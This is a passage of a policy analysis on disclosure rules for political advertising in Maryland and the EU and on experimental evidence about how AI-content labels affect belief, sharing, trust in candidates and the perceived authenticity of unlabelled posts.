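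A bill in Congress, the Honest Ads Act, would have placed similar duties on large platforms nationwide. The law firm Wiley's article *Washington Post Wins Legal Challenge Against Maryland's Political Disclosure Law* describes the bill's requirements as almost identical to Maryland's, so the ruling also casts doubt on the bill. A threshold that covered only the largest platforms would avoid burdening small newspapers like the *Cecil Whig*, but those platforms could still question whether carrying political ads is worth the effort.

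### The EU regulation and the platforms' withdrawal

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) covers political advertising in any medium, and the European Commission dates its full application to 10 October 2025. A message counts if it comes from a political actor, such as a party or candidate, or if it is designed and liable to influence a vote or a legislative process. The definition sets no minimum audience or price, so it includes a €20 advertisement for a village council candidate.

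Under the EU rule, the sponsor who buys an advertisement must declare that it is political and supply accurate information. The publisher must ask for that declaration, then attach a label naming the sponsor, any entity that controls the sponsor and the vote concerned. The label must stay on when others share the advertisement. It directs readers to a longer notice stating the amount paid, whether the money came from inside or outside the EU and, where feasible, the number of views. Audience size is therefore part of what must be disclosed once the duty already applies.

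Publishers must withdraw an advertisement if they can't promptly fill in missing information. They must keep the notices for seven years. Small firms get modest relief. The smallest need not keep these records if advertising is only a marginal sideline, and small and medium-sized publishers are exempt from annual reporting. The rules restrict foreign money in the last three months before a vote, when publishers may sell related advertising only to EU citizens, foreign residents entitled to vote, and EU-based organisations that foreigners do not control.

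The label and the notice do not have to show whether AI made the advertisement. A campaign that paid to run the mayor video in an EU country would need the political label under this regulation and the deep fake label under the AI Act. The publisher would be responsible for the first label and the deployer for the second.

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop serving political advertisements in the EU before the rules took effect. Kroeber-Riel (2024), in *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, gave Google's reasons: the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably at scale, no dependable data existed on every local election in 27 countries, and technical guidance might arrive only months before the deadline. Google had already stopped serving political advertisements in France, Canada and Brazil because of similar rules. Meta stopped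 delivering political, electoral and social issue advertisements in the EU on 6 October 2025. Its most specific complaint, in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), was about the limits on targeting, meaning the use of personal data to choose who sees an advertisement.

Labelling requirements alone do not seem to have made Meta and Google stop carrying political advertisements in the EU, since both companies already had their own. Meta had required a "paid for by" notice and kept a public archive of political advertisements since 2018. Google had required identity checks and a payer's name in EU election advertisements since 2019, and had also made advertisers disclose synthetic or digitally altered content. Once Google stopped carrying election advertisements in the EU, its AI disclosure rule no longer covered any there.

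Observers disagree about why Meta and Google banned political ads in the EU. Who Targets Me, a group that tracks political advertising, argues in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) that the EU overreached by regulating targeting, and that the platforms would probably have kept accepting political ads under a law limited to transparency and identity checks. Dachwitz, in the commentary *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* (2026), thinks the companies made a calculated choice to ban the ads rather than comply. Both accounts fit the incentives the Fourth Circuit described. Neither company has published the cost of complying, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

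The withdrawal affected some parties more than others. Who Targets Me reports that German parties and other political actors spent around €14 million on online advertisements in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for 2.75% of the spending on the major platforms. Compared with the AfD, the Greens spent about ten times as much, and the centre-right CDU and centre-left SPD each spent about five times as much. The group concludes that the loss of these advertisements probably helped shape the 2026 election in the state of Saxony-Anhalt, but the spending figures can't show how people would have voted if the parties had still been able to advertise. Dachwitz's *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern* (2026) found that the campaigns in eastern Germany seemed more varied without the advertisements, though the platforms' recommendation algorithms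 had become more important and rewarded populism.

A ban is also hard to enforce. Who Targets Me counted a few hundred advertisements mentioning German parties that got past Meta's ban, most of them with little reach and few from official campaigns. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found the same problem in Ireland, where Meta rejected the advertisements once it learned of them. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes platforms' systemic failures to enforce their rules during Hungary's April 2026 election. Advertisers who get past a ban have presumably not declared their advertisements political, so viewers may get less information than they did before the ban.

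The EU opened a pilot public archive of online political advertisements for voluntary use on 12 October 2026, a year after the two companies left, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026). The Commission also scheduled a meeting with interested parties for 4 November. Its page *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026) describes the meeting as a chance to review early experience and make the law clearer and easier to follow.

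Involving carriers still has advantages, because they know what an advertisement cost and how many people saw it, and a regulator can supervise a few large platforms more easily than thousands of buyers. American broadcasters have long announced their sponsors without giving up advertising, but they only have to make a short announcement about a payment they received themselves. Maryland required websites to publish and store much more, and the EU expects platforms to recognise political messages in dozens of local contexts. Platforms would face a burden similar to the EU's if they had to judge whether each advertisement was made with AI, and a lighter one if the advertiser declared the use of AI and the platform only displayed the declaration.

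### The unpaid viral post

None of these rules would require a notice from the private person whose post of the mayor video gets two million views. The 50,000-person test excludes the internet, and the FEC's online rule applies only if someone pays a fee. The EU regulation exempts posts that a platform spreads without payment, unless someone has paid the user to post them. Maryland told the Fourth Circuit that it doubted it could constitutionally regulate unpaid speech by anonymous commenters.

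Rules are easier to apply to paid advertisements because the sale happens before the audience sees anything, so the seller can question the buyer and refuse the advertisement. An unpaid post doesn't go through this step, and by the time it has reached 50,000 people, most of them may have seen it without a notice and its author may be offline.

The EU regulation comes closest to considering the audience of an unpaid speaker. It exempts political opinions that people express in a personal capacity, and its preamble lists factors that may help decide whether someone is doing so. These include whether the message goes to an indefinite number of people, whether the speaker is promoting a candidacy, and whether the speaker regularly campaigns on political issues. A public post by someone with 200 followers already goes to an indefinite number of people, so the first factor alone can hardly decide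 whether the exemption applies.

The gap matters more now than when legislators wrote these rules. Meta's ban still lets politicians post without paying, and Who Targets Me notes that political influencers reach millions of people that way. A campaign in the EU can no longer pay to promote the mayor video on Facebook under Meta's rules, but it can post the video on its own page and ask its supporters to share it.

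## Do AI labels change what people believe and do?

All these rules assume that a notice helps the people who see it. Researchers have tested this for AI labels, mostly in online survey experiments. Some report that labels work, others that they do nothing or backfire. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the experiments measured different things.

Suppose the mayor video carries the label "Made with AI". Some viewers will not notice it. A viewer who does may conclude that the mayor never gave the speech but still suspect that the pool will close. The same viewer might like the mayor less, share the video because it is funny, and lose some respect for the campaign that posted it. Noticing a label, judging an item authentic, believing its claim, adopting its point of view, sharing it and trusting the speaker are different outcomes, and a label can change one without changing the others.

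### Noticing the label and judging the image

In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site led by academics. Everyone read the same text, but the picture was either the original press photograph or a closely matched AI image, with or without a line naming its source. Participants could then ask for the site's newsletter before the researchers asked them whether the image was AI-generated.

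| Picture with the article | Said it was AI-generated | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Photograph with agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image with AI label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

In the last group, the caption contained the answer, yet barely half the readers answered correctly. Readers spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average, so they were not rushing. But they were asked after they had left the article, so some may have seen the label and forgotten it. The differences in newsletter requests are small enough to be due to chance, although the experiment could rule out only average effects larger than about 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points.

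The differences were much larger when readers were grouped by what they believed about the picture. Those who thought it was AI-generated requested the newsletter about ten percentage points less often and rated the site lower, even if they had seen the genuine photograph. Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive behaviour, but they did not assign beliefs at random, and someone who already distrusts news sites may be both quicker to suspect AI and less likely to request a newsletter. When they isolated the change in belief caused by the random labelling, the site's perceived quality still fell, but the estimate for newsletter requests was too imprecise to show whether belief affected them.

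Labels have a larger effect when people have just seen them. The two experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, with 7,579 Americans in total, used real social media posts with AI images that fact-checkers had found misleading. In the second, labels lowered the image's credibility by 0.34 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), or about a third of a point on a five-point scale if one standard deviation is about one point. Even here, some participants said they had at first missed the small banner under the image.

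### Believing a claim and supporting a policy

Participants in this research are usually volunteers from paid survey sites, so the results are hard to generalise to a whole country. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, instead used a panel of British adults recruited by a survey company from randomly chosen postal addresses. The 3,861 participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, on a page that looked like BBC News. For about half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

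The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in learning more about the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It had no measurable effect on support for the policy or general concern about misinformation. The drop in perceived accuracy was much smaller among people who had first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI, although the researchers had expected the explanation to make it larger. Part of the drop may therefore come from unfamiliarity with generative AI. About half of respondents in mid-2024 had heard little or nothing about the technology, so the drop could be smaller today.

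Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label lowered a headline's perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. Participants assumed that AI had done all the work on labeled headlines, though they did not equate "AI-generated" with "false". One reader in the experiment by Adena and colleagues similarly inferred from the caption under the AI image that AI had also written the article.

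The same problem arises with pictures. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labels made AI images seem less authentic, as intended, but they also lowered belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. An accurate article on flood defences would therefore lose some credibility if its editor labelled an AI illustration. Labelling only some posts also affected how people judged the unlabelled ones.

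The press release *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026) describes an experiment in China. Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang showed 433 people short science posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Labels made true posts seem less credible and false posts seem more credible. In the *Journal of Science Communication*, Lin and Zhang suggest that people associate machines with objectivity, which makes false posts that sound factual more believable.

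A simpler explanation is that the label may only have made readers less sure of their judgement. Lin and Zhang had chosen true posts that an earlier group of readers found convincing and false posts that the group found fairly unconvincing, so less certainty would move ratings of both kinds towards the middle of the scale and produce the same result. The word "detected" in the label could also have suggested that someone had checked the post. The loss for true posts, about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, is similar to what Wang and colleagues found in Britain. The gain for false posts is unusual and needs to be replicated, ideally with more convincing falsehoods.

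AI labels affect a message's persuasiveness less than its perceived accuracy. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues asked 1,601 Americans for their views on one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, before and after they read an argument for it written by GPT-4o. One group was told that an "expert AI model" wrote the argument, another that a human policy expert did, and a third saw no label.

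On average, the arguments raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The rise was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label, a difference well within chance. Within the margin of error, the label could have reduced the arguments' effect by up to 1.7 points, which is less than a fifth. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief does not explain the result. The label also did not change the argument's perceived accuracy or people's willingness to share it. The accuracy finding differs from the British result, perhaps because the word "expert" offset some distrust, or because people on paid survey sites know AI better than the average Briton.

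In both experiments, the label did not change support for the policy, as one would expect if readers judge an argument by its reasons. Gallegos and colleagues chose logical, evidence-based messages on topics where few people had firm opinions. They expect that a label might do more to reduce the persuasiveness of personal stories or messages tailored to small groups.

Warning people about persuasion may protect them better than telling them that AI wrote the content. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants talked with an AI model set up to change their minds, and a general warning beforehand gave some protection to those who read it. In one of the studies, another group was also told the model's purpose in the conversation, which is closer to a sponsorship announcement than to a "Made with AI" label.

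### Videos that people know are fake

Labels on deepfakes call for a stricter test, because viewers who know a video is fake should ignore what it shows. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) examined whether they do. In the second of three experiments, 275 Americans watched a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret, admit to taking a bribe. They then rated whether the official was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

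| What participants saw | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, after a general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| Deepfake, after a warning that this video was one | 0.62 |
| Real video with noise over the confession | −0.29 |

The specific warning removed most of the video's influence, but more than a third of the gap between the first and last rows remained. The video influenced even participants who said they believed the warning. The general warning lowered the guilt ratings almost as much, although it did little to convince people that the video was fake. When the researchers put the specific warning on a genuine recording, the guilt rating was 1.29 instead of 2.18, so a mistaken label on a real confession would help a corrupt official.

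These groups had only 34 to 48 people each. The official was also a fictional character, and some participants may have treated the video as part of the story they had to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they cannot rule this out. A third experiment, with 223 British participants, used a new video in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Viewers who were warned again leaned towards believing it.

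A fake video can also keep hurting a person's reputation after viewers stop believing it. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in which fact-checks made viewers less likely to think that fake footage of politicians was real, but didn't repair the politicians' reputations. The negative feelings had largely faded by the end of the week, but a fake released two days before a vote could still harm a candidate. It is also unclear how to make warnings more effective. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* tested a fake video of a witness accusing someone of a crime, and found that discrediting the witness as well did not add to the warning's effect.

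### Labels about process and labels about harm

The experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues also compared the effects of process labels and harm labels. The first experiment, with 3,223 people, included these three labels:

| Outcome | "AI-Generated" | "Manipulated" | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the post's claim | 0.14 SD lower | 0.27 SD lower | 0.23 SD lower |
| Stated willingness to share | No clear change | Lower | Lower |
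| Helped people understand how the image was made | Most | 0.21 SD less than "AI-Generated" | 0.38 SD less than "AI-Generated" |
| Helped people judge whether it was true | Least | 0.17 SD more than "AI-Generated" | 0.15 SD more than "AI-Generated" |

The label "AI-Generated" explained the image's origin best. It lowered belief a little but didn't discourage people from sharing, which may be because people also share things for reasons besides accuracy, such as entertainment.

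In the second experiment, the researchers combined the messages. A statement that AI had generated the image lowered belief by an average of 0.18 SD, and a statement that it could mislead people lowered belief by an average of 0.14 SD. A label with both statements lowered belief by 0.34 SD compared with no label. Neither statement increased the other's effect. Effects on sharing were weaker than in the first experiment, and many were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. It is therefore reasonably well established that both kinds of label reduce belief in misleading images, but less certain that harm labels reduce sharing.

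The harm labels also had the advantage of always being right, because every image in these experiments was misleading. A real platform would first have to work out which images mislead, and could get it wrong.

The wording of a label matters too. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite earlier research in which people took "AI Generated" as a description of the technique but "Manipulated" and "Deepfake" as signs of an intent to mislead. FSU's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* reports that people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". The policy paper *Labeling AI-Generated Content* recommends deciding what a label is for before designing it. "Made with AI" suits a rule meant to explain where content came from, but a rule meant to stop people spreading a fake also needs a warning.

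### What a disclaimer costs a candidate

A label can also change what people think of the speaker. In 2024, researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy ran an online experiment with about 1,000 people. Participants watched two advertisements for made-up candidates, and some of the advertisements carried an AI disclaimer, lead researcher Scott Brennen said in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Viewers who saw a disclaimer found the candidate behind the advertisement less trustworthy and less appealing, and were more inclined to report the advertisement, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*.

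AI disclaimers in political ads hurt candidates most when the ads attacked an opponent. Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds* quotes Brennen's finding that viewers rated the target of the attack as more trustworthy and appealing than the attacker.

The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants tested two versions of an advertisement for a mock mayoral election, one made without AI and one in which AI generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Some viewers of each version saw the disclaimer "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence". According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, approval dropped sharply when the disclaimer appeared, even in the version made without AI. Viewers paid more attention to the advertisement at that point,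 but they also became more sceptical. Large type lowered trust, while many viewers never noticed small type, so campaigns have good reason to print the disclaimer as small as the law permits.

Political consultants make these advertisements and have an interest in showing that disclaimers are harmful. The disclaimer also contained the word "manipulated", which suggests deceit, so "Made with AI" might have hurt the candidate less. But the result agrees with the New York University study and with research outside politics. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether disclosure was voluntary or required. In an experiment on public health messages, Long, Oyewole and colleagues (2025) found that disclosure hurt a message's credibility more when it came late than when it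 accompanied the message.

If a rival's campaign labels its fake video of the mayor, few people will mind that the label loses it votes. But a label could also lose the mayor votes for using an AI-voiced translation of a real speech. A campaign that breaks the rule by hiding its use of AI avoids this loss unless someone finds out, which gives it an advantage over campaigns that comply.

### How far the experiments apply to real feeds

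Most of these experiments showed people one or two items and questioned them immediately afterwards. On a platform, the same person might scroll past hundreds of posts in one sitting, many with labels. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that labels have less effect when people see them repeatedly, and they expect people to miss more labels in a busy feed. The effects of visible labels in surveys are therefore probably nearer the upper end of the effects they would have on a platform.

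Most experiments also recorded what people said they would share, which may differ from what they do share. Adena and colleagues came closer to measuring real behaviour by letting people request a newsletter, although nobody received one. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites recent studies in which engagement fell for content with AI labels, and warns that this could discourage creators from disclosing. One creator told LeeYouk and Karahalios of a similar fear, that viewers would see a label, assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past.

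The AI content in these experiments is now old. Clark and Lewandowsky made their first deepfake with face-swapping software, and GPT-4o wrote the policy arguments in June 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that larger models are more persuasive, so arguments from newer models may persuade people more, with or without a label. For video, better fakes could make labels more useful, because viewers can no longer spot the flaws themselves. But better fakes could also leave a stronger impression that a label cannot undo. Only new experiments with current models can show which effect is larger.

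Data from platforms would answer many of these questions, but outsiders can rarely get it. CSMaP's *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections* describes how its researchers searched Meta's and Google's public archives of political advertisements for AI use. The archives' exportable data left out the AI labels, so the team had to look through the advertisements by hand for a small grey line reading "digitally created". Tech Policy Press has called on companies that build and distribute AI content to share more data on how labels affect audiences. Platforms could test whether a label affects sharing by showing it to a random half of users and comparing how often each half shares the post.

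### Judging labels by what people learn

Defenders of labelling can accept that labels hardly reduce persuasion and still value them for telling people how content was made. On this view, researchers should measure whether people learn this from the label. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 31% of people who saw no label thought AI had written the argument, compared with 94.6% of those who saw the AI label. In the experiment by Adena and colleagues, the label raised the share who identified the AI image from 45.8% to only 51.6%. Neither label changed people's opinions or behaviour much, but the first was far better at telling people that AI was involved. A regulator who looked only at persuasion would not learn that the second label needed to be more prominent or more memorable.

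Readers who reject a sound, factually correct argument because AI wrote it have made a mistake, so a label that makes a message less persuasive isn't always an improvement. Gallegos and colleagues corrected the factual errors in their messages, so a steep fall in persuasion would have been worrying. People also want to know whether AI was used for its own sake. In the New York University study, participants from both parties preferred disclaimers on any advertisement that used AI, even when the use was innocuous.

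Critics can reply that this information also lowers belief in true claims and trust in honest speakers. People who dislike AI are arguably entitled to discount content made with it, just as voters may discount a candidate whose donors they dislike. But the critics' reply is stronger when a label leads people to a false conclusion, as when participants in Altay and Gilardi's experiments assumed that AI had done everything. More specific wording, such as "AI illustration, article by our staff", could prevent some of these mistakes. However, LeeYouk and Karahalios cite a study in which detailed disclosures led news readers not only to check sources more often, but also to report less trust and subscribe less.

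The case for judging labels by the information they give is strongest for arguments, translations and illustrations. It is much weaker for the mayor video, where a label is meant to stop people from believing the speech happened and blaming the mayor for it. If the warnings in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments are a guide, a prominent label would achieve much of this, but some viewers would still hold the speech against the mayor. The mayor would also need a clear public correction saying that the pool is staying open, and the platform might need to stop recommending the video or take it down.

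## Does labelling some content make the rest look real?

Labels can also change how people judge posts without one. If some videos in a feed say "Made with AI", a viewer may take the missing label on the mayor video as a sign that a camera recorded it. This side effect matters when choosing a trigger, because the trigger also determines which AI-generated posts circulate without a label.

### Warnings on some false headlines

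Researchers first found the pattern with fact-checks. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false political headlines, formatted like Facebook posts. One group saw no warnings. The other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", a warning Facebook introduced after the 2016 election, on six of the false headlines. Participants rated each headline's accuracy, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

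The warnings lowered the average rating of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. But the average rating rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. This is the implied truth effect, in which unmarked claims seem more accurate because other claims carry warnings. All of these changes were small, and the rises were about a third as large as the fall.

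In a second experiment, 1,568 people who sometimes share political content said which headlines they would consider sharing. The warning was now the word "FALSE", stamped in red across the picture on 12 of the 16 false headlines. A third group saw these stamps plus a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true headlines.

| Share of headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
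|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |

When fact-checkers use only "FALSE" stamps, an unstamped headline may have passed a check or never been checked. Pennycook and colleagues show mathematically that someone who reasons correctly about probabilities should therefore trust it slightly more than if there were no stamps. If fact-checkers also stamp approved headlines "TRUE", an unstamped headline has clearly not been checked, so the extra trust should disappear. In the experiment, people were less willing to share unstamped headlines when both stamps were used than when there were no stamps at all.

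The extra trust was partly justified, because 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines shown to the middle group were true, compared with half of all headlines shown to the first group. But trust in the four unstamped false headlines also rose, by slightly more than trust in the true ones.

On real platforms, fact-checkers reach far fewer falsehoods than they did in the experiment. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that if fewer than a third of false headlines get a warning, the warnings will on balance increase both belief in false news and its spread. In their first experiment, ratings fell about three times as much for a headline with a warning as they rose for each headline without one, which puts the break-even point nearer a quarter. They add that this rise may be smaller if people believe most headlines go unchecked.

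### A real photograph can carry a false claim

In the implied authenticity effect, unlabelled images or posts seem more likely to be real because others carry AI labels. The policy paper *Labeling AI-Generated Content* raised this possibility in 2023. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* raised a similar question about an "implied un-manipulated effect".

A fact-check warning is about a claim, while an AI label is only about how a picture was made. People who see no AI label on the photograph of the empty pool are right to think it is real, but they would be wrong to trust its false caption as well.

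The survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested whether people make this mistake. Participants in the United States and the EU judged the claims in 24 social media posts. Each post paired a human-made or AI-generated image with a true or false claim, with six posts for each combination. One false post used a press photograph to support a story about an unknown species in Chernobyl. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw labels on every AI-generated image, and a third group saw labelling that was wrong for one in three images.

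People in the two groups with labels doubted true claims beside labelled AI images, and they were also more likely than the control group to believe false claims beside human-made images. The labels did help people reject false claims beside AI-generated images, which they did 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. Across all posts, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

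Labelling more images would not necessarily solve this problem. In the second group, every unlabelled image was human-made, but the researchers found no clear difference between this group and the mislabelled group in how they judged claims beside human-made images. Complete and accurate labelling could stop people from mistaking an AI-generated image for a photograph, but they could still treat a photograph as proof of its caption.

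### Labelled and unlabelled posts on Instagram

*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tests directly for spillover from AI labels. In April 2025, 877 Instagram users in Germany viewed 12 mock Instagram posts, mostly about politics. Six contained news photographs of real events, and six contained AI-generated or AI-altered images, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring.

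One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random for each person, were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". The "Misleading" label came with a line saying that the post contained AI-generated media. For every post, participants rated whether the event in the picture had taken place, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

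| Type of post | Change in perceived authenticity compared with the group that saw no labels |
|---|---|
| AI image labelled "AI-generated" | −0.091 |
| AI image labelled "Misleading" | −0.093 |
| All unlabelled posts | +0.019 |
| Unlabelled news photographs | +0.024 |
| Unlabelled AI images | +0.011 (not statistically significant) |

The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled posts by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. They raised it for unlabelled posts by 0.057 standard deviations, about one-fifth as much. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that platforms should label as much AI-generated content as possible, because even a small increase in trust could do harm across many unlabelled fakes.

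The last two rows of the table make the result less worrying. The increase was clear only for genuine news photographs, and believing those more does not mislead anyone. For unlabelled AI images, where extra trust does harm, the true effect could be zero. But the difference between the two rows could also be due to chance, and the researchers say their study was too small to tell whether it was. Their participants were also young, averaging 31, and unusually skilled at using the internet.

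Suppose the harmful effect is real and as large as the overall spillover, 0.019. Labels that lower belief by 0.091 would still reduce average belief in AI images if they covered more than about 17% of them. At 30% coverage, average belief would fall by about 0.014. This calculation assumes the spillover is the same at every level of coverage, but the experiment tested only 50%. The average reduction also wouldn't help the mayor if the pool video was among the 70% without a label.

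### Other tests of the spillover

In the larger experiments reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, labelling only some AI-generated content made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

*It Works When It Works*, by Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), reports the main contrary result. They tested whether people who had seen labelled AI images were more likely to think that a human had made later, unlabelled AI images. The total effect was close to zero, which they explain as two reactions cancelling out. The labels implied that unlabelled images were authentic, but also reminded people that AI images were around, which made them more sceptical in general.

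This explanation is plausible but harder to establish than the total effect, because researchers can randomly assign who sees a label but not who becomes sceptical. If it is right, the balance between the two reactions could vary between feeds, and a total effect of zero would not mean that labels had no side effects. General scepticism can also do harm by making people doubt real recordings of the mayor.

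Online experiments provide evidence of a small implied authenticity effect, but they don't reliably show how large it would be on a platform. The evidence for the implied truth effect is somewhat stronger, because Pennycook and colleagues found it in both of their experiments and could remove it with "TRUE" stamps.

### A feed with 1,000 posts

Suppose AI made 200 of the 1,000 posts in a feed, and 30% of those 200 are labelled. That rate is plausible, since LeeYouk and Karahalios cite an audit in which platforms had labelled 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified. The feed then has 60 labelled posts and 940 unlabelled ones. AI made 140 of the unlabelled posts, so the probability that an unlabelled post is AI-made is 140/940, or about 15%.

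A reader may know that AI made 200 of the posts but assume that 90% of those are labelled. This reader expects 180 labelled posts and 820 unlabelled ones, of which AI made only 20. The reader therefore estimates the probability that an unlabelled post is AI-made at 20/820, or about 2.4%, which is six times too low. The error comes entirely from overestimating the share of AI-made posts that are labelled.

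In general, if AI made a share *p* of all posts and a share *c* of those carry a label, the probability that an unlabelled post is AI-made is *p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*). With *p* at 20%, this gives:

| Coverage | Unlabelled posts | AI-made posts among them | Probability that an unlabelled post is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| 30% | 940 | 140 | 14.9% |
| 60% | 880 | 80 | 9.1% |
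| 90% | 820 | 20 | 2.4% |
| 100% | 800 | 0 | 0% |

If labels cover 30% of AI-generated posts, the probability that an unlabelled post is AI-generated falls from 20% to 14.9%. Readers are right to trust unlabelled posts slightly more than they would without any labels, but the danger is that they trust them much more than this drop justifies.

Real readers may do worse than the one in the example, because they don't know how many posts AI made. Someone who sees 60 labels and assumes they cover 90% of AI-made posts would infer that there are only about 67 such posts. That leaves about seven among the 940 unlabelled posts, so this reader would put the probability that an unlabelled post is AI-made below 1%.

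### Every exemption adds unlabelled posts

Exempting small audiences or certain subjects leaves more AI-made posts unlabelled. Suppose AI made 200 of 1,000 posts, and a law requires labels only on AI-made posts about politics and health from accounts with more than 10,000 followers. If those accounts published 80 of the AI-made posts, and 30 of those were about politics or health, full compliance would label only 15% of AI-made posts. AI would have made 170 of the 970 unlabelled posts, or 17.5%. A reader who has heard only that "AI content must now carry a label" may still assume that nearly all AI content is labelled.

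Before their survey, Höltervennhoff and colleagues held focus groups with 18 participants. Some saw no need for a label on an AI picture of a dog or a pie but wanted one on a picture of a politician. They found it hard to draw the line, and they expected trouble if only some AI images had labels. In the end, most participants wanted labels on all AI-generated images.

Some exemptions do more harm than others, though. Exempting obvious fantasy, like the sphinx over the Eiffel Tower, adds to the unlabelled content but deceives no one, so a legislator should judge an exemption by how many realistic AI-made posts it leaves unlabelled. An exemption for private accounts does poorly on this test because it would cover realistic videos like the one of the mayor.

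The effect also depends on whether viewers can tell which content a rule covers. If every paid advertisement made with AI had to carry a label, and nearly all did, viewers could reasonably conclude that an unlabelled one was not made with AI. Viewers can usually recognise an advertisement because advertisers have to identify it as one. They would find it much harder to tell whether a rule based on follower numbers covered a clip that had passed through several accounts. Labelling nearly all the AI content in a narrow, recognisable category could therefore mislead people less than labelling only some of it in a broad category.

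This advantage depends on viewers being able to distinguish the categories, and they may not. The campaign's paid version of the mayor video would carry a label, while the copy on a private account with 200 followers would not. Someone used to seeing AI labels on advertisements could mistake the private copy for a real recording.

### Telling readers what a missing label means

The obvious remedy is to correct the false assumption about coverage. *Labeling AI-Generated Content* recommends stating precisely what a label does and doesn't cover. A platform could add a line such as "Many AI-generated posts have no label". In the worked example, a reader who knew coverage was 30% would reach the right answer.

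The closest evidence comes from the second experiment by Pennycook and colleagues. Before the task, they told participants that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, and told the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps that an unstamped headline could be unchecked or true. Afterwards, 38.3% of this group still said that unstamped headlines had passed a check, and people were still more willing to share unstamped falsehoods.

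But participants had some reason to answer this way. According to the figures they were given, fact-checkers had approved 12 of the 20 unstamped headlines. Everyone who saw stamps also received the explanation, so the experiment can't show how large the effect would have been without it. A better test would show everyone the same partly labelled feed, tell a random half how much AI-generated content goes unlabelled, and compare how the two halves judge the unlabelled posts.

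Höltervennhoff and colleagues also told participants that the platform labelled images that might be AI-generated, yet people still used the labels as clues to whether the claims were true. A notice may therefore have to include both the warning that an unlabelled image may still come from AI and the warning that a real image may accompany a false claim, which is a lot to fit into a small label.

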